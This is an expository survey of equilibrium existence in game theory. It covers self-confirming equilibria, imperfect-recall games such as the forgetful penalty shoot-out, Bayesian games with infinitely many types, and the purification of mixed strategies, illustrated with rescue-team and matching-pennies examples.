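We can let players hold any beliefs about those they can't see that fit what they observe, rather than fixing those beliefs. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, define an equilibrium in which each player's strategy is a best response to their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play but may be wrong about situations that never arise. Battigalli had independently introduced the idea in 1987 under the name conjectural equilibrium.

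Formenti gives a version of self-confirming equilibrium for simultaneous games. After play, each player receives a message that depends on everyone's actions, such as their own payoff or the actions of certain players. A player's conjecture about the others is confirmed if, given the player's own action, it implies the same distribution of messages as the others' true strategies produce. In a self-confirming equilibrium, every player responds optimally to a confirmed conjecture.

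Suppose both rescue teams go north, each believing that the other has gone south. If they learn nothing afterwards, nothing contradicts their beliefs, and the profile is a self-confirming equilibrium. If each team learns its own utility, it gets 0 instead of the 3 it expected, and the result contradicts its belief. The same result would also contradict a belief that the other team stayed at home. Treating unseen players as absent is therefore hard to sustain over repeated play if players can observe their true payoffs.

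Every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming, whatever messages the players receive. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. A player who conjectures those strategies correctly is therefore playing a best response to the conjecture, and the conjecture predicts the right messages. Since every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, it also has a self-confirming equilibrium, and there is a pure self-confirming equilibrium if the original game has a pure Nash equilibrium.

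This gives the ring a pure equilibrium after all. Suppose player 1 is on A and players 2 and 3 are on B, and each player learns only the action of the player they see. Player 3 sees player 2 on B and would switch to A if it seemed free, but gains nothing by switching if they correctly believe that player 1 is on A. The other two have no reason to switch either, so the profile is self-confirming.

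Formenti points out that less informative feedback enlarges the set of self-confirming equilibria, because it can refute fewer conjectures. Hiding actions therefore never removes a pure equilibrium in this model. It can remove one in the perceived game, because players must ignore anyone whose actions they can't see, even when guessing those actions correctly would have given them no reason to change their own.

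The drawback is that self-confirming equilibrium may rule out very little. *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (2020) notes that with no restrictions on feedback, conjectural equilibrium excludes only strictly dominated strategies, those that are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. If the rescue teams learn nothing, all four combinations of north and south are self-confirming, since each team can believe that the other went to the opposite site.

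One way to narrow this down is peer-confirming equilibrium, which Elliot Lipnowski and Evan Sadler introduced. *Equilibria of nonatomic anonymous games* (2020) explains that players must be right about their neighbours, and it must be common belief that everyone is right about their neighbours and responds optimally. A team can no longer believe that the other stayed at home, because staying at home is never a best response. But both teams could still go north, each believing that the other had gone south.

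According to Formenti, self-confirming and Nash equilibria coincide if players can both work out their own payoffs from their messages and learn the same about the others whatever action they take themselves. The second condition fails in Battigalli and colleagues' social network, where users observe only their payoffs. An active user can work out x exactly from the payoff, without knowing who the other users are or even that they exist, but an inactive user gets 0 whatever x is and so learns nothing about x.

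For example, suppose two users each have α = 1, and let x be half of the other user's activity. In the Nash equilibrium both choose an activity of 2, since 1 + 2/2 = 2, and each gets a payoff of 2. But suppose user 1 believes x is −2. User 1 then stays inactive, gets 0 as expected, and never discovers the mistake. User 2 correctly finds x is 0 and chooses an activity of 1. This is a self-confirming equilibrium, although user 1 could get 1.125 by choosing an activity of 1.5. Battigalli and colleagues show that when users update their beliefs in this way, the set of inactive users can only grow.

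Even the rule that every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming depends on players trusting their conjectures. Formenti shows that a mixed Nash equilibrium may fail to be self-confirming when players fear that all their models of the others may be wrong. Suppose a player is indifferent between an action that yields 1 for certain and an action that yields 0 or 2 with equal probability, depending on what an opponent does. If the player fears that these probabilities are slightly off, the second action becomes less attractive than the first, and the player no longer wants to mix. Formenti therefore proves existence through a stricter concept, robust Nash equilibrium, in which every action a player uses must remain optimal despite this fear. Such an equilibrium exists if the penalty that players attach to departures from their models varies continuously.

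## Does an equilibrium exist when players hold beliefs about what they cannot see?

A player can hold beliefs about unseen players' hidden moves or private facts instead of treating those players as absent. Finite games with hidden moves or private facts have a mixed equilibrium, but an equilibrium may not exist if players forget their own moves and randomise separately at each decision, or if there are infinitely many possible private facts.

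### Game trees and backward induction

A game tree represents moves in sequence, branching out from a single starting point. At each point before the end, one player or chance chooses a branch, and each path ends with the players' payoffs. An information set is a group of points that the player choosing there can't tell apart. These points must all offer the same actions, since otherwise the player could tell them apart by the actions available. If every information set contains a single point, players see all earlier moves, and the game has perfect information.

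Suppose player 1 in matching pennies shows a coin first, and player 2, who wins if the faces differ, sees it before choosing. Backward induction starts with player 2's choice, which is best when it is the opposite of player 1's. Player 1 therefore loses either way and may as well show heads. This gives a pure equilibrium in which player 1 shows heads and player 2 plans to show the opposite of whatever player 1 shows.

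The method works in every finite game with perfect information. Ernst Zermelo used a similar argument for chess in 1913, and Harold Kuhn proved the general result in 1953. We start at the points where every branch ends the game, pick a best action for the player who moves there, and replace the point with the resulting payoffs. At a chance move, we take the average of the payoffs. We repeat this until we reach the start of the game, which gives each player a definite action at every point where they move.

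No player can gain by following a different plan. At the last points where another plan differs, switching back to the original plan's actions can't lower the player's payoff, because backward induction chose a best action given what follows. Repeating this up the tree turns the other plan into the original one without lowering the payoff.

The resulting equilibrium is subgame-perfect, meaning it remains an equilibrium if play starts from any later point. Other pure equilibria may lack this property. For example, if the second rescue team sees where the first has gone but plans to go north regardless, the first team's best response is to go south. This is an equilibrium, but if the first team went north anyway, the second would do better to abandon its plan.

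Backward induction starts from the last move, and a game that can go on forever may not have one. *Non-existence of subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium in perfect information games with infinite horizon* (Flesch, Kuipers and colleagues, 2014) constructs a game of this kind that has no subgame-perfect equilibrium, not even an approximate one.

Hiding a move can remove the pure equilibrium. When player 2 sees player 1's coin, player 2 has four complete plans.

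| | Always heads | Always tails | Same face as player 1 | Opposite face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 shows heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Player 1 shows tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

If player 1 covers the coin, player 2's two decision points merge into one information set, and player 2 must act on a belief about the coin. The last two plans are no longer possible because they require seeing the coin. The columns for the other two plans form the original matching pennies table, which has no pure equilibrium.

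### Random plans and random decisions

A pure strategy in a game tree is a complete plan that specifies an action at each of the player's information sets. Leyton-Brown and Wright stress in *Game Theoretic Analysis* that the plan includes even decisions that it prevents from arising. A player using a mixed strategy draws one complete plan at random before play starts, while a player using a behavioural strategy randomises separately at each information set.

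A player has perfect recall if they always remember which of their information sets they have passed through and what they did at each one. Kuhn's theorem shows that mixed and behavioural strategies are equivalent for such a player. For every strategy of one kind, some strategy of the other kind gives every outcome the same probability, whatever the other players do.

For example, suppose a player chooses A or B and, after B, chooses G or H. A mixed strategy assigns probability 1/2 to the plan (A, G), 1/8 to (B, G) and 3/8 to (B, H). Under the equivalent behavioural strategy, the player chooses B with probability 1/2 and then G with probability (1/8)/(1/2) = 1/4. The second probability is calculated only from the plans that begin with B, so the player has to remember having chosen B.

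Behavioural strategies are also much shorter to write down than mixed strategies. If a player chooses between two actions at each of ten decisions, a mixed strategy assigns probabilities to 1,024 complete plans, but a behavioural strategy needs only ten probabilities.

In a finite game tree, each player has finitely many complete plans, so Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in mixed strategies. If every player has perfect recall, Kuhn's theorem implies that there is an equivalent equilibrium in behavioural strategies.

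### Wichardt's counterexample

*Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall* (Wichardt, 2008) showed that a finite game without perfect recall may have no equilibrium in behavioural strategies. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a variation of Wichardt's game called the forgetful penalty shoot-out. A shooter chooses left or right before the whistle, then forgets that choice and chooses again just before kicking. The shot misses if the two choices differ. Otherwise it goes to the chosen side and scores unless the goalkeeper, who doesn't know either choice, dives the same way.

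The table lists the shooter's payoffs in Tewolde and colleagues' game. The goalkeeper's payoffs are the negatives of these.

| Shooter's two choices | Goalkeeper dives left | Goalkeeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | −1 | 3 |
| Left, right | −1 | −1 |
| Right, left | −1 | −1 |
| Right, right | 3 | −1 |

A shooter who randomises separately at each decision risks a mismatch. Every best response for the shooter is therefore to choose the same side for certain at both decisions, whatever probabilities the goalkeeper uses. The goalkeeper's best response is then to dive to that side for certain, but in that case the shooter would rather switch to the other side. So there is no equilibrium in behavioural strategies.

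The game doesn't have even a close approximation to an equilibrium. The shooter can always expect at least 1 by aiming for the side where the goalkeeper is less likely to dive. The goalkeeper can always hold the shooter to 0 or less, because with separate randomisation the probabilities of left twice and right twice can't both exceed 1/4. In every profile, the two players' possible gains from switching therefore add up to at least 1, so one of them could gain at least 1/2.

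This is consistent with Nash's theorem, which applies to the game where the shooter randomises over the four complete plans. In that game's equilibrium, the shooter draws "left, left" or "right, right" with probability 1/2 each, and the goalkeeper dives to either side with probability 1/2. The shooter's expected payoff is 1. Two separate coin tosses would produce a mismatch half the time and reduce this payoff to 0. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) points out that playing such a mixed strategy requires some memory of earlier actions, which the shooter doesn't have.

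Nash's 1950 proof doesn't work for behavioural strategies because it requires the set of best responses to be convex, and here it may not be. If the goalkeeper is equally likely to dive either way, "left, left" and "right, right" are both best responses. The behavioural strategy halfway between them is to toss a coin at each decision, which is not a best response. The shooter's expected payoff multiplies the probabilities of the two decisions, so it isn't linear in the shooter's own strategy.

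Continuity can also fail if play can return to the same point. *On Nash-solvability of n-person graphical games under Markov's and a priori realizations* (Gurvich and Naumova, 2021) studies a game in which two players take turns to stop or pass, and chance decides who starts. Player 1 would most like the game to go on forever, and would rather stop it than have player 2 stop it. Player 2 would most like player 1 to stop the game, and least like it to go on forever.

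Suppose the players randomise afresh at every turn. If player 2 stops with any positive probability, the game will eventually end, so player 1 prefers to stop it immediately. Player 2 then prefers always to pass. But if player 2 always passes, player 1 does too, and player 2 would rather stop. No equilibrium exists, because even a tiny probability of stopping rules out endless play. If the players instead draw their choices once, before the game starts, payoffs are continuous and Nash's theorem applies.

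### Teams as forgetful players

Few people forget which way they have just decided to shoot, but a team can have the same problem, because its members may know different things and can't communicate during play. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a contest between two teams, each of whose members share the same payoff, as equivalent to a game between two players with imperfect recall.

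Suppose two team-mates make the shooter's two decisions. If they can toss a shared coin beforehand, they can play the mixed strategy and expect 1. If they can only randomise independently, the team is in the same position as the forgetful shooter.

An equilibrium exists again if we require only that neither team-mate can gain by changing their own decision alone. The team-mates and the goalkeeper are then three separate players in a finite game, and all three tossing fair coins is an equilibrium. Neither team-mate can gain alone because the other's choice is still random. The team's expected payoff is 0, but it would be 1 against the same goalkeeper if both team-mates chose left for certain.

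In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) develop several versions of this idea, called multiselves equilibria, and prove that every finite game has at least one of each type. Such an equilibrium can pay far less than the best possible outcome, even with a single player. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, a player makes two decisions without remembering the first, and gets 1 for left twice, 2 for right twice and 0 for a mismatch. Left twice is a multiselves equilibrium however large the payoff for right twice is, because changing either decision alone gives 0.

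Forgetful players may also not know whether they have been in the same situation before, which game theorists call absentmindedness. Suppose a driver passes three identical exits, and gets 6 for leaving at the third and 0 otherwise. A complete plan has to treat the exits alike, so the driver either leaves at the first exit or never leaves. Both plans give 0, and so does any mixture of them. But a driver who continues with probability 2/3 at each exit leaves at the third with probability 4/27, and so has an expected payoff of 8/9. Mixed strategies can't reproduce this behavioural strategy, although they can reproduce every behavioural strategy when there is no absentmindedness.

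### How hard it is to tell whether an equilibrium exists

A game with imperfect recall is not guaranteed to have a behavioural equilibrium, so existence has to be checked for each game. Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen showed in *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance* that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard even for two-player zero-sum games without chance moves.

Tewolde and colleagues show that the problem is probably harder than that. Telling games with an equilibrium from games without even an approximate one is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that most complexity theorists believe is larger than NP. The difficulty comes from checking a proposed equilibrium, which can itself be hard because it requires showing that no player has a better strategy. Deciding whether an exact equilibrium exists is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a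 real solution.

Their proof builds the penalty shoot-out into a larger game. Player 2 can stop immediately or continue, in which case chance may lead the players to the shoot-out or to a problem for player 1 that is hard to solve. There is no equilibrium in which they reach the shoot-out with positive probability. An equilibrium therefore exists only if player 2 is willing to stop, which depends on whether player 1 can achieve a certain score in the hard problem.

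*Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis, 2026) gives a method for determining whether a game has a behavioural equilibrium. The method uses the fact that expected payoffs are polynomials in the probabilities of the players' actions, such as 6c²(1 − c) for a driver who continues with probability c. It solves a series of increasingly accurate approximations and, for almost all games, needs only finitely many steps to find a behavioural equilibrium or prove that none exists.

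*Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) gives a condition that guarantees an equilibrium. We first restore the players' memories and find a behavioural equilibrium of the resulting game. If players behave the same way in all the situations they could not originally tell apart, it is also an equilibrium of the original game. The shoot-out does not meet this condition, because a shooter who remembers the first choice repeats it and so behaves differently after left than after right.

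### Private facts and Bayesian games

In a Bayesian game, each player has a type, which stands for everything they privately know. Chance draws the types from a known joint distribution, players learn their own types, and then all choose actions at the same time. Payoffs can depend on both types and actions. A strategy specifies an action, possibly random, for each type the player might have.

Each player uses their own type to form beliefs about the others' types, then combines those beliefs with the others' strategies to form beliefs about the others' actions.

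Suppose the second rescue team has a truck with probability 1/2, and only that team knows whether it does. Without a truck, it can't rescue anyone in the north. Each team's payoff is still its marginal contribution to the number of people rescued. The table lists the teams' expected payoffs, with team 1's first.

| Team 2 goes north | With or without a truck | Only with a truck | Only without a truck | Never |
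|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 goes north | 1.5, 0 | 1.5, 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 2 |
| Team 1 goes south | 2, 1.5 | 1, 1.5 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

This is an ordinary finite game, so Nash's theorem applies. One of its equilibria is pure, with team 1 going north and team 2 going south whether or not it has a truck.

Any Bayesian game with finitely many players, types and actions reduces to a finite game in the same way, because each player has finitely many plans. It therefore has a mixed equilibrium. Players move only once, so they have perfect recall, and by Kuhn's theorem they can randomise separately for each type.

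John Harsanyi, who introduced Bayesian games in 1967, defined equilibrium in two ways. In a Harsanyi equilibrium, no player can gain on average by changing strategy before learning their type, while in a Bayesian equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy after learning it. With finitely many types, the two are equivalent if every type has positive probability. For example, if a player could gain 1 when they have a type with probability 1/10, they could gain 1/10 on average by changing only what they do when they have that type.

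A Bayesian equilibrium exists even if the players disagree on the probabilities, because we can treat each type as a separate player with its own beliefs and apply Nash's theorem. *Games of incomplete information, ergodic theory, and the measurability of equilibria* (Simon, 2003) extends this to countably many situations, if each situation involves only finitely many of these separate players and each player's payoffs are bounded. The proof takes equilibria of larger and larger finite parts of the game and finds a limit.

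### Infinitely many types

A player's type is often a continuous quantity, such as the value a bidder places on a painting. In 1985, Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber gave conditions under which such games have an equilibrium. The action sets must be compact, and payoffs must vary continuously with the actions, without becoming arbitrarily steep for some types. Both conditions hold if each player has finitely many actions. The types must also satisfy a condition called absolute continuity of information. Together, these conditions guarantee a Harsanyi equilibrium in distributional strategies, which are joint distributions of a player's type and action.

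Absolute continuity means that any event with probability zero under independent types also has probability zero under the actual distribution of types. Under independent types, each player's type keeps its own distribution but is drawn independently of the others. The condition holds if the types are in fact independent or if there are finitely many of them.

*Locally Finite Knowledge Structures* (2011) notes that the condition fails if two players see exactly the same continuous quantity. If two players read the same perfectly precise thermometer, their readings always agree, but two independent readings from a continuous range would agree with probability zero. The condition would hold if each player had their own thermometer with an independent, continuously distributed error.

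Absolute continuity matters because it makes expected payoffs continuous in the players' strategies. Suppose two players both see a number x drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and each shows heads if the nth binary digit of x is 0 and tails if it is 1. Their coins always match, whatever n is. But as n grows, the digit switches more and more often as x changes, and each player's distributional strategy approaches tossing a fair coin regardless of x. Under these limiting strategies the coins match only half the time, so the expected payoff from matching jumps.

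A game can still have an equilibrium when this condition fails. *Bayesian games with nested information* (Jacobovic and Solan, 2024) studies games in which each player knows everything the next player knows. This includes games in which all players see the same thermometer. If there are finitely many actions and possible payoffs, such a game has a Bayesian ε-equilibrium for every positive ε, meaning that almost no type can gain more than ε by changing action. With more than two players, it is an open question whether an exact equilibrium always exists.

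#### Simon's game

Simon's 2003 paper also contains a three-player game, with two actions per player, that has no measurable equilibrium. A strategy is measurable if the probability distribution assigns a definite probability to the set of situations in which the strategy prescribes any given behaviour. A strategy that is not measurable may not have an expected payoff.

Chance tosses a fair coin for each position in a sequence that is infinite in both directions. Player 1 can't tell this sequence from its mirror image around position 0, and players 2 and 3 can't tell it from its mirror image around the midpoint between positions 0 and 1. Each player therefore considers two sequences equally likely. They play a version of matching pennies in which players 2 and 3 want to match player 1, player 1 wants to differ from them, and the toss at position 0 affects player 1's payoffs.

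Player 1's best action depends on what players 2 and 3 would do at both sequences player 1 considers possible. Their best actions depend on what player 1 would do at further sequences. One reflection followed by the other shifts the sequence by one place, so the chain of possible sequences almost always continues forever in both directions. Each chain is countable, so it has an equilibrium by Simon's result for countable games. Picking one equilibrium for each chain gives an equilibrium of the whole game, but no equilibrium built this way is measurable.

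In one kind of equilibrium, player 1 randomises throughout the chain, and a single number describes the strategies of players 2 and 3 at each point. Every two steps, this number rises by 2, falls by 2 or stays the same, depending on the coin tosses. It therefore follows a random walk, and in the long run it spends almost none of its time within any fixed distance of zero. But if the strategies were measurable, the number would be within some fixed distance of zero 90% of the time, so the strategies cannot be measurable.

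In almost all the remaining cases, player 1, or players 2 and 3 together, would alternate between the two actions along the chain. Such alternation can't be measurable either, because no measurable rule determines which action comes first for almost every chain. To pick an equilibrium for each of uncountably many chains, we need the axiom of choice, and Simon concludes that existence is "as much a philosophical issue as a mathematical one".

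#### Hellman's game and approximate equilibria

According to *A Game with No Bayesian Approximate Equilibria* (Hellman, 2012; in print 2014), Simon's game has measurable Bayesian ε-equilibria for every positive ε. Hellman's game has only two players with two actions each, but it has no measurable Bayesian ε-equilibrium when ε is below 1/100, because some type can always gain more than ε by changing strategy. The game still has none after small changes to the payoffs or the beliefs. Unlike players in Simon's game, who always know their own payoffs, players in Hellman's game never know theirs for certain.

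Simon and Tomkowicz (2017) point out in *A Bayesian Game without epsilon equilibria* that Hellman's game does have an approximate equilibrium in Harsanyi's sense. If types with a total probability of 0.001 could each gain 1, the strategies would not form a Bayesian ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1, but the player would gain only 0.001 on average by correcting those types. Simon and Tomkowicz construct a three-player game in which even this weaker kind of equilibrium doesn't exist for any ε up to 1/1000.

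The table shows which measurable equilibria exist in each game, where "approximate" means for every positive ε.

| Game | Exact | Approximate for every type | Approximate on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hellman | No | No | Yes |
| Simon and Tomkowicz | No | No | No |

All three games have equilibria that are not measurable. Hellman gives two reasons to disregard them: nobody can construct the strategies explicitly, and their payoffs have no well-defined expected values.

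*Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) proves that equilibria exist under a form of absolute continuity that lets players disagree about the probabilities. It also shows that a modified version of Hellman's game violates this condition.

Economists often replace a large finite set of types with a continuous range to make the calculations easier, but Hellman warns that an equilibrium may then no longer exist. Simon's game would have an equilibrium if each player could observe only a limited number of the coin tosses, because there would then be finitely many types and Harsanyi's result would apply.

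## Can private information bring pure equilibria back?

Giving players private information can restore a pure equilibrium that was lost when actions were hidden. A pure strategy then specifies one action for each piece of information a player might have. The player never randomizes, but can still seem unpredictable to anyone who lacks that information.

### Matching pennies with private preferences

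Suppose each player in matching pennies gets a small bonus for showing heads, on top of the point they win or lose. Player 1's bonus, x, and player 2's bonus, y, are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and s. Each player learns only their own bonus.

Let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 show heads, as seen by someone who doesn't know the bonuses. Player 1 expects 2q − 1 + x from heads and 1 − 2q from tails, so shows heads when x is above a cutoff of 2 − 4q. Player 2, who wins if the faces differ, expects 1 − 2p + y from heads and 2p − 1 from tails, so shows heads when y is above a cutoff of 4p − 2.

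A bonus exceeds a cutoff c with probability 1 − c/s, which gives two equations:

p = 1 − (2 − 4q)/s and q = 1 − (4p − 2)/s.

The table shows their solution for three values of s.

| Largest bonus s | Player 1 shows heads if x is above | Player 2 shows heads if y is above | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.353 | 0.588 | 0.647 | 0.412 |
| 0.1 | 0.0487 | 0.0512 | 0.513 | 0.488 |
| 0.01 | 0.00499 | 0.00501 | 0.501 | 0.499 |

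As the bonuses shrink, both frequencies approach 1/2, their value in the mixed equilibrium of the original game. If the bonuses were instead drawn uniformly from −s to s, both cutoffs would be 0 and the frequencies would be exactly 1/2 for every s.

In the original game, a player has no reason to choose the equilibrium probabilities over any others. Here, a player strictly prefers one face unless their bonus is exactly at the cutoff, which happens with probability zero. Neither player tries to produce a particular frequency.

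### Which equilibria Harsanyi's theorem covers

John Harsanyi proved the general result, the purification theorem, in 1973. In the version presented in *ECO2030* (Osborne, 2018), each player's payoff from each action profile gets a small random shock that only that player observes. The shocks are independent and have smooth continuous distributions. For almost every finite game, each mixed equilibrium is a limit of pure equilibria of the games with shocks as the shocks shrink to zero.

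The theorem doesn't select one equilibrium over another. In Osborne's example, two people want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Like the rescue game, it has two pure equilibria and a mixed one, in which each person chooses their favourite with probability 2/3. Each person's payoff from Bach then varies with their mood, by an amount drawn uniformly between −σ and σ. If σ is below 1, it is still an equilibrium for both to go to Bach whatever their moods, or for both to go to Stravinsky. In a third equilibrium, each person chooses Bach when their payoff from it is above a cutoff, so they choose their favourite with probability 1/2 + 1/(4σ + 6). This is 0.625 when σ is 0.5, and it approaches 2/3 as σ shrinks to 0.

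Harsanyi's theorem covers regular equilibria. Roughly, an equilibrium is regular if a small change in the payoffs moves it slightly without making it disappear. If we drew a game's payoffs at random from a continuous distribution, all its equilibria would be regular with probability 1. *Empirical Equilibrium* (2018) cautions that "games of interest are not randomly chosen", since many are institutions that people have shaped over years or centuries.

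One of Nash's own examples has an equilibrium that isn't regular. Two players each get 1 if both choose their first action and 0 otherwise, so both choosing the second action is an equilibrium. Now disturb the game by adding small payoff shocks that are equally likely to favour either action. Without the shocks, the first action is never worse than the second, so with them each player chooses it at least half the time. Each player therefore expects at least 1/2 from the first action, which outweighs any small shock, so both always choose it. The equilibrium in which both choose the second action is therefore not the limit of any equilibria of these disturbed games.

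Games that unfold over time often have equilibria that aren't regular. V. Bhaskar gave an example in 1998 in which each person lives for two periods, with two units of food when young and none when old. The young can give one unit to the old, and everyone would rather have one unit in each period than two when young. If people can see the whole past, there is a pure equilibrium in which each young person gives as long as everyone before them did.

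Suppose instead that each young person sees only what the previous one did. Someone who sees no gift is supposed to punish this by giving nothing. But the next person will see only that the punisher gave nothing, and will give them nothing in turn. The punisher would lose their own pension, so they would rather give. No pure subgame-perfect equilibrium therefore includes gifts, but a mixed one does. In it, people give after seeing a gift and randomise after seeing none.

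Private shocks destroy this mixed equilibrium, which works only because indifferent people can respond differently to the two things they might see. Suppose each person has a private degree of generosity. The previous person's action doesn't affect this person's payoff, so anyone with a strict preference does the same thing whatever they saw. Giving then no longer earns a pension, so nobody gives if the shocks are small.

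*Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* finds a similar obstacle in a repeated game where players cooperate or defect in each period. It considers mixed equilibria in which players remember only the previous period. For almost all distributions of shocks, these are not limits of equilibria with the same short memory. In *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, Bhaskar and Stinchcombe (2024) use this difficulty to test which equilibria are reasonable, adding independent shocks to the payoffs at every end point of a game tree.

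### Signals that don't affect payoffs

Private information can restore a pure equilibrium even if it has nothing to do with payoffs. In *Private Information and Pure-Strategy Equilibria* (1982), Roy Radner and Robert Rosenthal proved that a game with finitely many players and moves always has a pure equilibrium if each player observes a private signal that meets two conditions. The signal must be independent of the other players' signals and payoffs, and its distribution must be atomless, which means that no single value has positive probability.

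For example, suppose each rescue team notices the second at which its radio came on, and every second of the minute is equally likely. In the mixed equilibrium, each team goes north with probability 3/5. A team can reproduce this by going north if its radio came on in the first 36 seconds of the minute. The other team knows nothing about that time, so it faces the same probabilities as before and its best responses don't change.

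Unlike Harsanyi's shocks, these signals leave the players indifferent. A team has no reason to prefer the 36-second rule to another rule, but also no reason to abandon it.

#### When signals are correlated

Radner and Rosenthal used another version of matching pennies to show that independence matters. The pair of signals (x₁, x₂) is uniformly distributed over the triangle where 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ 1. Player 1 sees x₁ and player 2 sees x₂, and neither signal affects the payoffs.

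Either player can guarantee an expected payoff of 0 by tossing a coin. Since the payoffs always add up to 0, both must get 0 in equilibrium. If player 1 could predict player 2's choice better than chance for a range of signals, player 1 could get more than 0. So for almost every signal x₁, player 1 must think player 2 is equally likely to choose heads or tails.

Given x₁, player 2's signal is uniformly distributed between x₁ and 1. If player 2 uses a pure strategy, the signals at which player 2 shows heads must therefore fill exactly half of the interval from x₁ to 1, for almost every x₁. Subtracting one such interval from another shows that these signals must fill half of every interval between 0 and 1, however short. No measurable set can do this, because around almost every point a small enough interval lies almost entirely inside the set or almost entirely outside it. So the game has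 no pure equilibrium, though it has a mixed one in which both players ignore their signals and show heads with probability 1/2.

But player 2 can come close. Suppose both players divide the range of signals into 1,000 equal strips and play heads and tails on alternate strips. Most signals then reveal almost nothing about the other player's coin, and neither player can gain more than 0.004 on average by changing strategy.

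*Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies*, which Radner and Rosenthal wrote with Robert Aumann and others in 1983, shows that this works under fairly weak conditions. A pure strategy can replace any mixed one with almost no effect on anyone's expected payoff, whatever the others do. The main requirement is that each player's signal has an atomless distribution conditional on everyone else's signals. This fails if both players of matching pennies see the same signal. Each could then predict the action the other's pure strategy prescribes, and in any pure profile one of them could gain at least 1 by switching strategies.

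He and Sun (2018), in *Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Bayesian Games*, give a condition for exact pure equilibria that covers Radner and Rosenthal's theorem and several later ones. A player's information may affect their own payoff in any way, but only part of it may affect the others' payoffs or imply anything about the others' information. Whatever that part turns out to be, the rest must still include some continuously distributed detail, which the player can use in place of a coin. Conversely, He and Sun prove that if a given information structure guarantees a pure equilibrium in every game whose payoffs don't depend on the players' information, then it must satisfy the condition.

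#### When there are infinitely many actions

The number of actions matters too. *On a private information game without pure strategy equilibria* gives a two-player game with no pure equilibrium. The game meets the usual conditions, except that each player can choose any number from −1 to 1.

According to Hosoya and Yu (2021), in *On the Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies in Games with Infinite Action Sets*, exact purification extends to countably many actions, but with uncountably many it requires a far richer space of signals than applied work normally uses. They prove that approximate purification still works if the action sets are compact and payoffs are continuous in the actions. The pure strategies they construct use only finitely many actions. Cartwright and Wooders (2009), in *On equilibrium in pure strategies in games with many players*, show that approximately pure equilibria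 exist close to any Bayesian equilibrium if there are enough players.

### When all players maximise the same expected payoff

None of these conditions on signals is needed if the players share a payoff. Suppose that each player observes one of finitely many signals, that all players know how likely each combination of signals is, and that everyone wants to maximise the expected value of the same function W. The game then always has a pure equilibrium, even if the signals are correlated, identical or uninformative.

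To prove this, let a plan specify one action for each signal a player might see. Each player has finitely many plans, so some profile of mixed strategies gives the highest possible expected W. With the other players' strategies fixed, expected W is the average of what each of player 1's plans would yield, weighted by the probability of using it. No plan can yield more than the maximum, so every plan that player 1 uses with positive probability must yield the maximum. Player 1 can therefore use one of them for certain without lowering expected W. Repeating this for each player in turn gives a profile in which everyone uses a single plan and expected W is still at its maximum. Nobody can raise expected W by changing their plan, so the profile is a pure equilibrium.

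*Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) proves the same for teams that act over several periods with different private observations. A shared random signal doesn't help such a team either, because it only selects among deterministic plans, and their average payoff can't exceed that of the best one. *The Quantum Advantage in Decentralized Control* (2022) shows this for one-off decisions.

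A team can also get stuck at other pure equilibria. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) distinguishes globally optimal plans from plans that are only "person-by-person optimal", which no member can improve alone. When the members share a payoff, the person-by-person optimal plans are exactly the Nash equilibria.

The proof requires expected payoffs to be linear, so it doesn't cover the absentminded driver, who does better by randomising at each exit than by following any deterministic plan.

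A potential function guarantees a pure equilibrium, just as a shared payoff does. Suppose that, for every combination of signals, any change in a player's action changes that player's payoff and the function W by the same amount. Then a change of plan also changes the player's expected payoff and expected W by the same amount, so any combination of plans that maximises expected W is a pure equilibrium. Payoffs equal to marginal contributions have this property, so the rescue game where only team 2 knows whether it has a truck has a pure equilibrium.

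With infinitely many signals, a best profile of pure strategies is harder to find because a sequence of pure strategies may approach a coin toss, as in the example with binary digits. Einy and Haimanko (2022), in *Pure-strategy Equilibrium in Bayesian Potential Games with Absolutely Continuous Information*, solve this by first finding a best profile with randomising allowed, then replacing the strategies with pure ones, one player at a time. They assume Milgrom and Weber's absolute continuity of information, but the signals needn't be atomless. Radner and Rosenthal's triangle of signals satisfies this condition, so a game with a shared payoff would always have a pure equilibrium under those signals, even though matching pennies has none.

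### What this means for the three-player ring

The perceived game of the ring has no pure equilibrium. But if the players correctly predict what the unseen player does, every profile that covers both A and B is a pure equilibrium.

Sharing a payoff isn't enough on its own to bring pure equilibria back. Suppose all three players receive the total welfare as their utility but still treat the unseen player as absent. Each perceives a welfare of 2 when on a different resource from the player they see, and 1 when on the same one. Their preferences are the same as before, so there is still no pure equilibrium. When player 1 is on A and the other two are on B, for example, player 3 believes that moving to A would raise welfare from 1 to 2, but it is already 2. The pure equilibrium disappears because each player ignores the action they can't see, so the three maximise different functions despite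 sharing a goal.

Correct beliefs can include uncertainty. Suppose a fault sends player 1 to the wrong resource one time in ten. If player 1 aims for A and the others are on B, welfare averages 1.9, and player 3 could raise it to 2 by moving to A. Those choices are no longer an equilibrium, but there are other equilibria in which players 2 and 3 choose different resources, so welfare is 2 wherever player 1 ends up.

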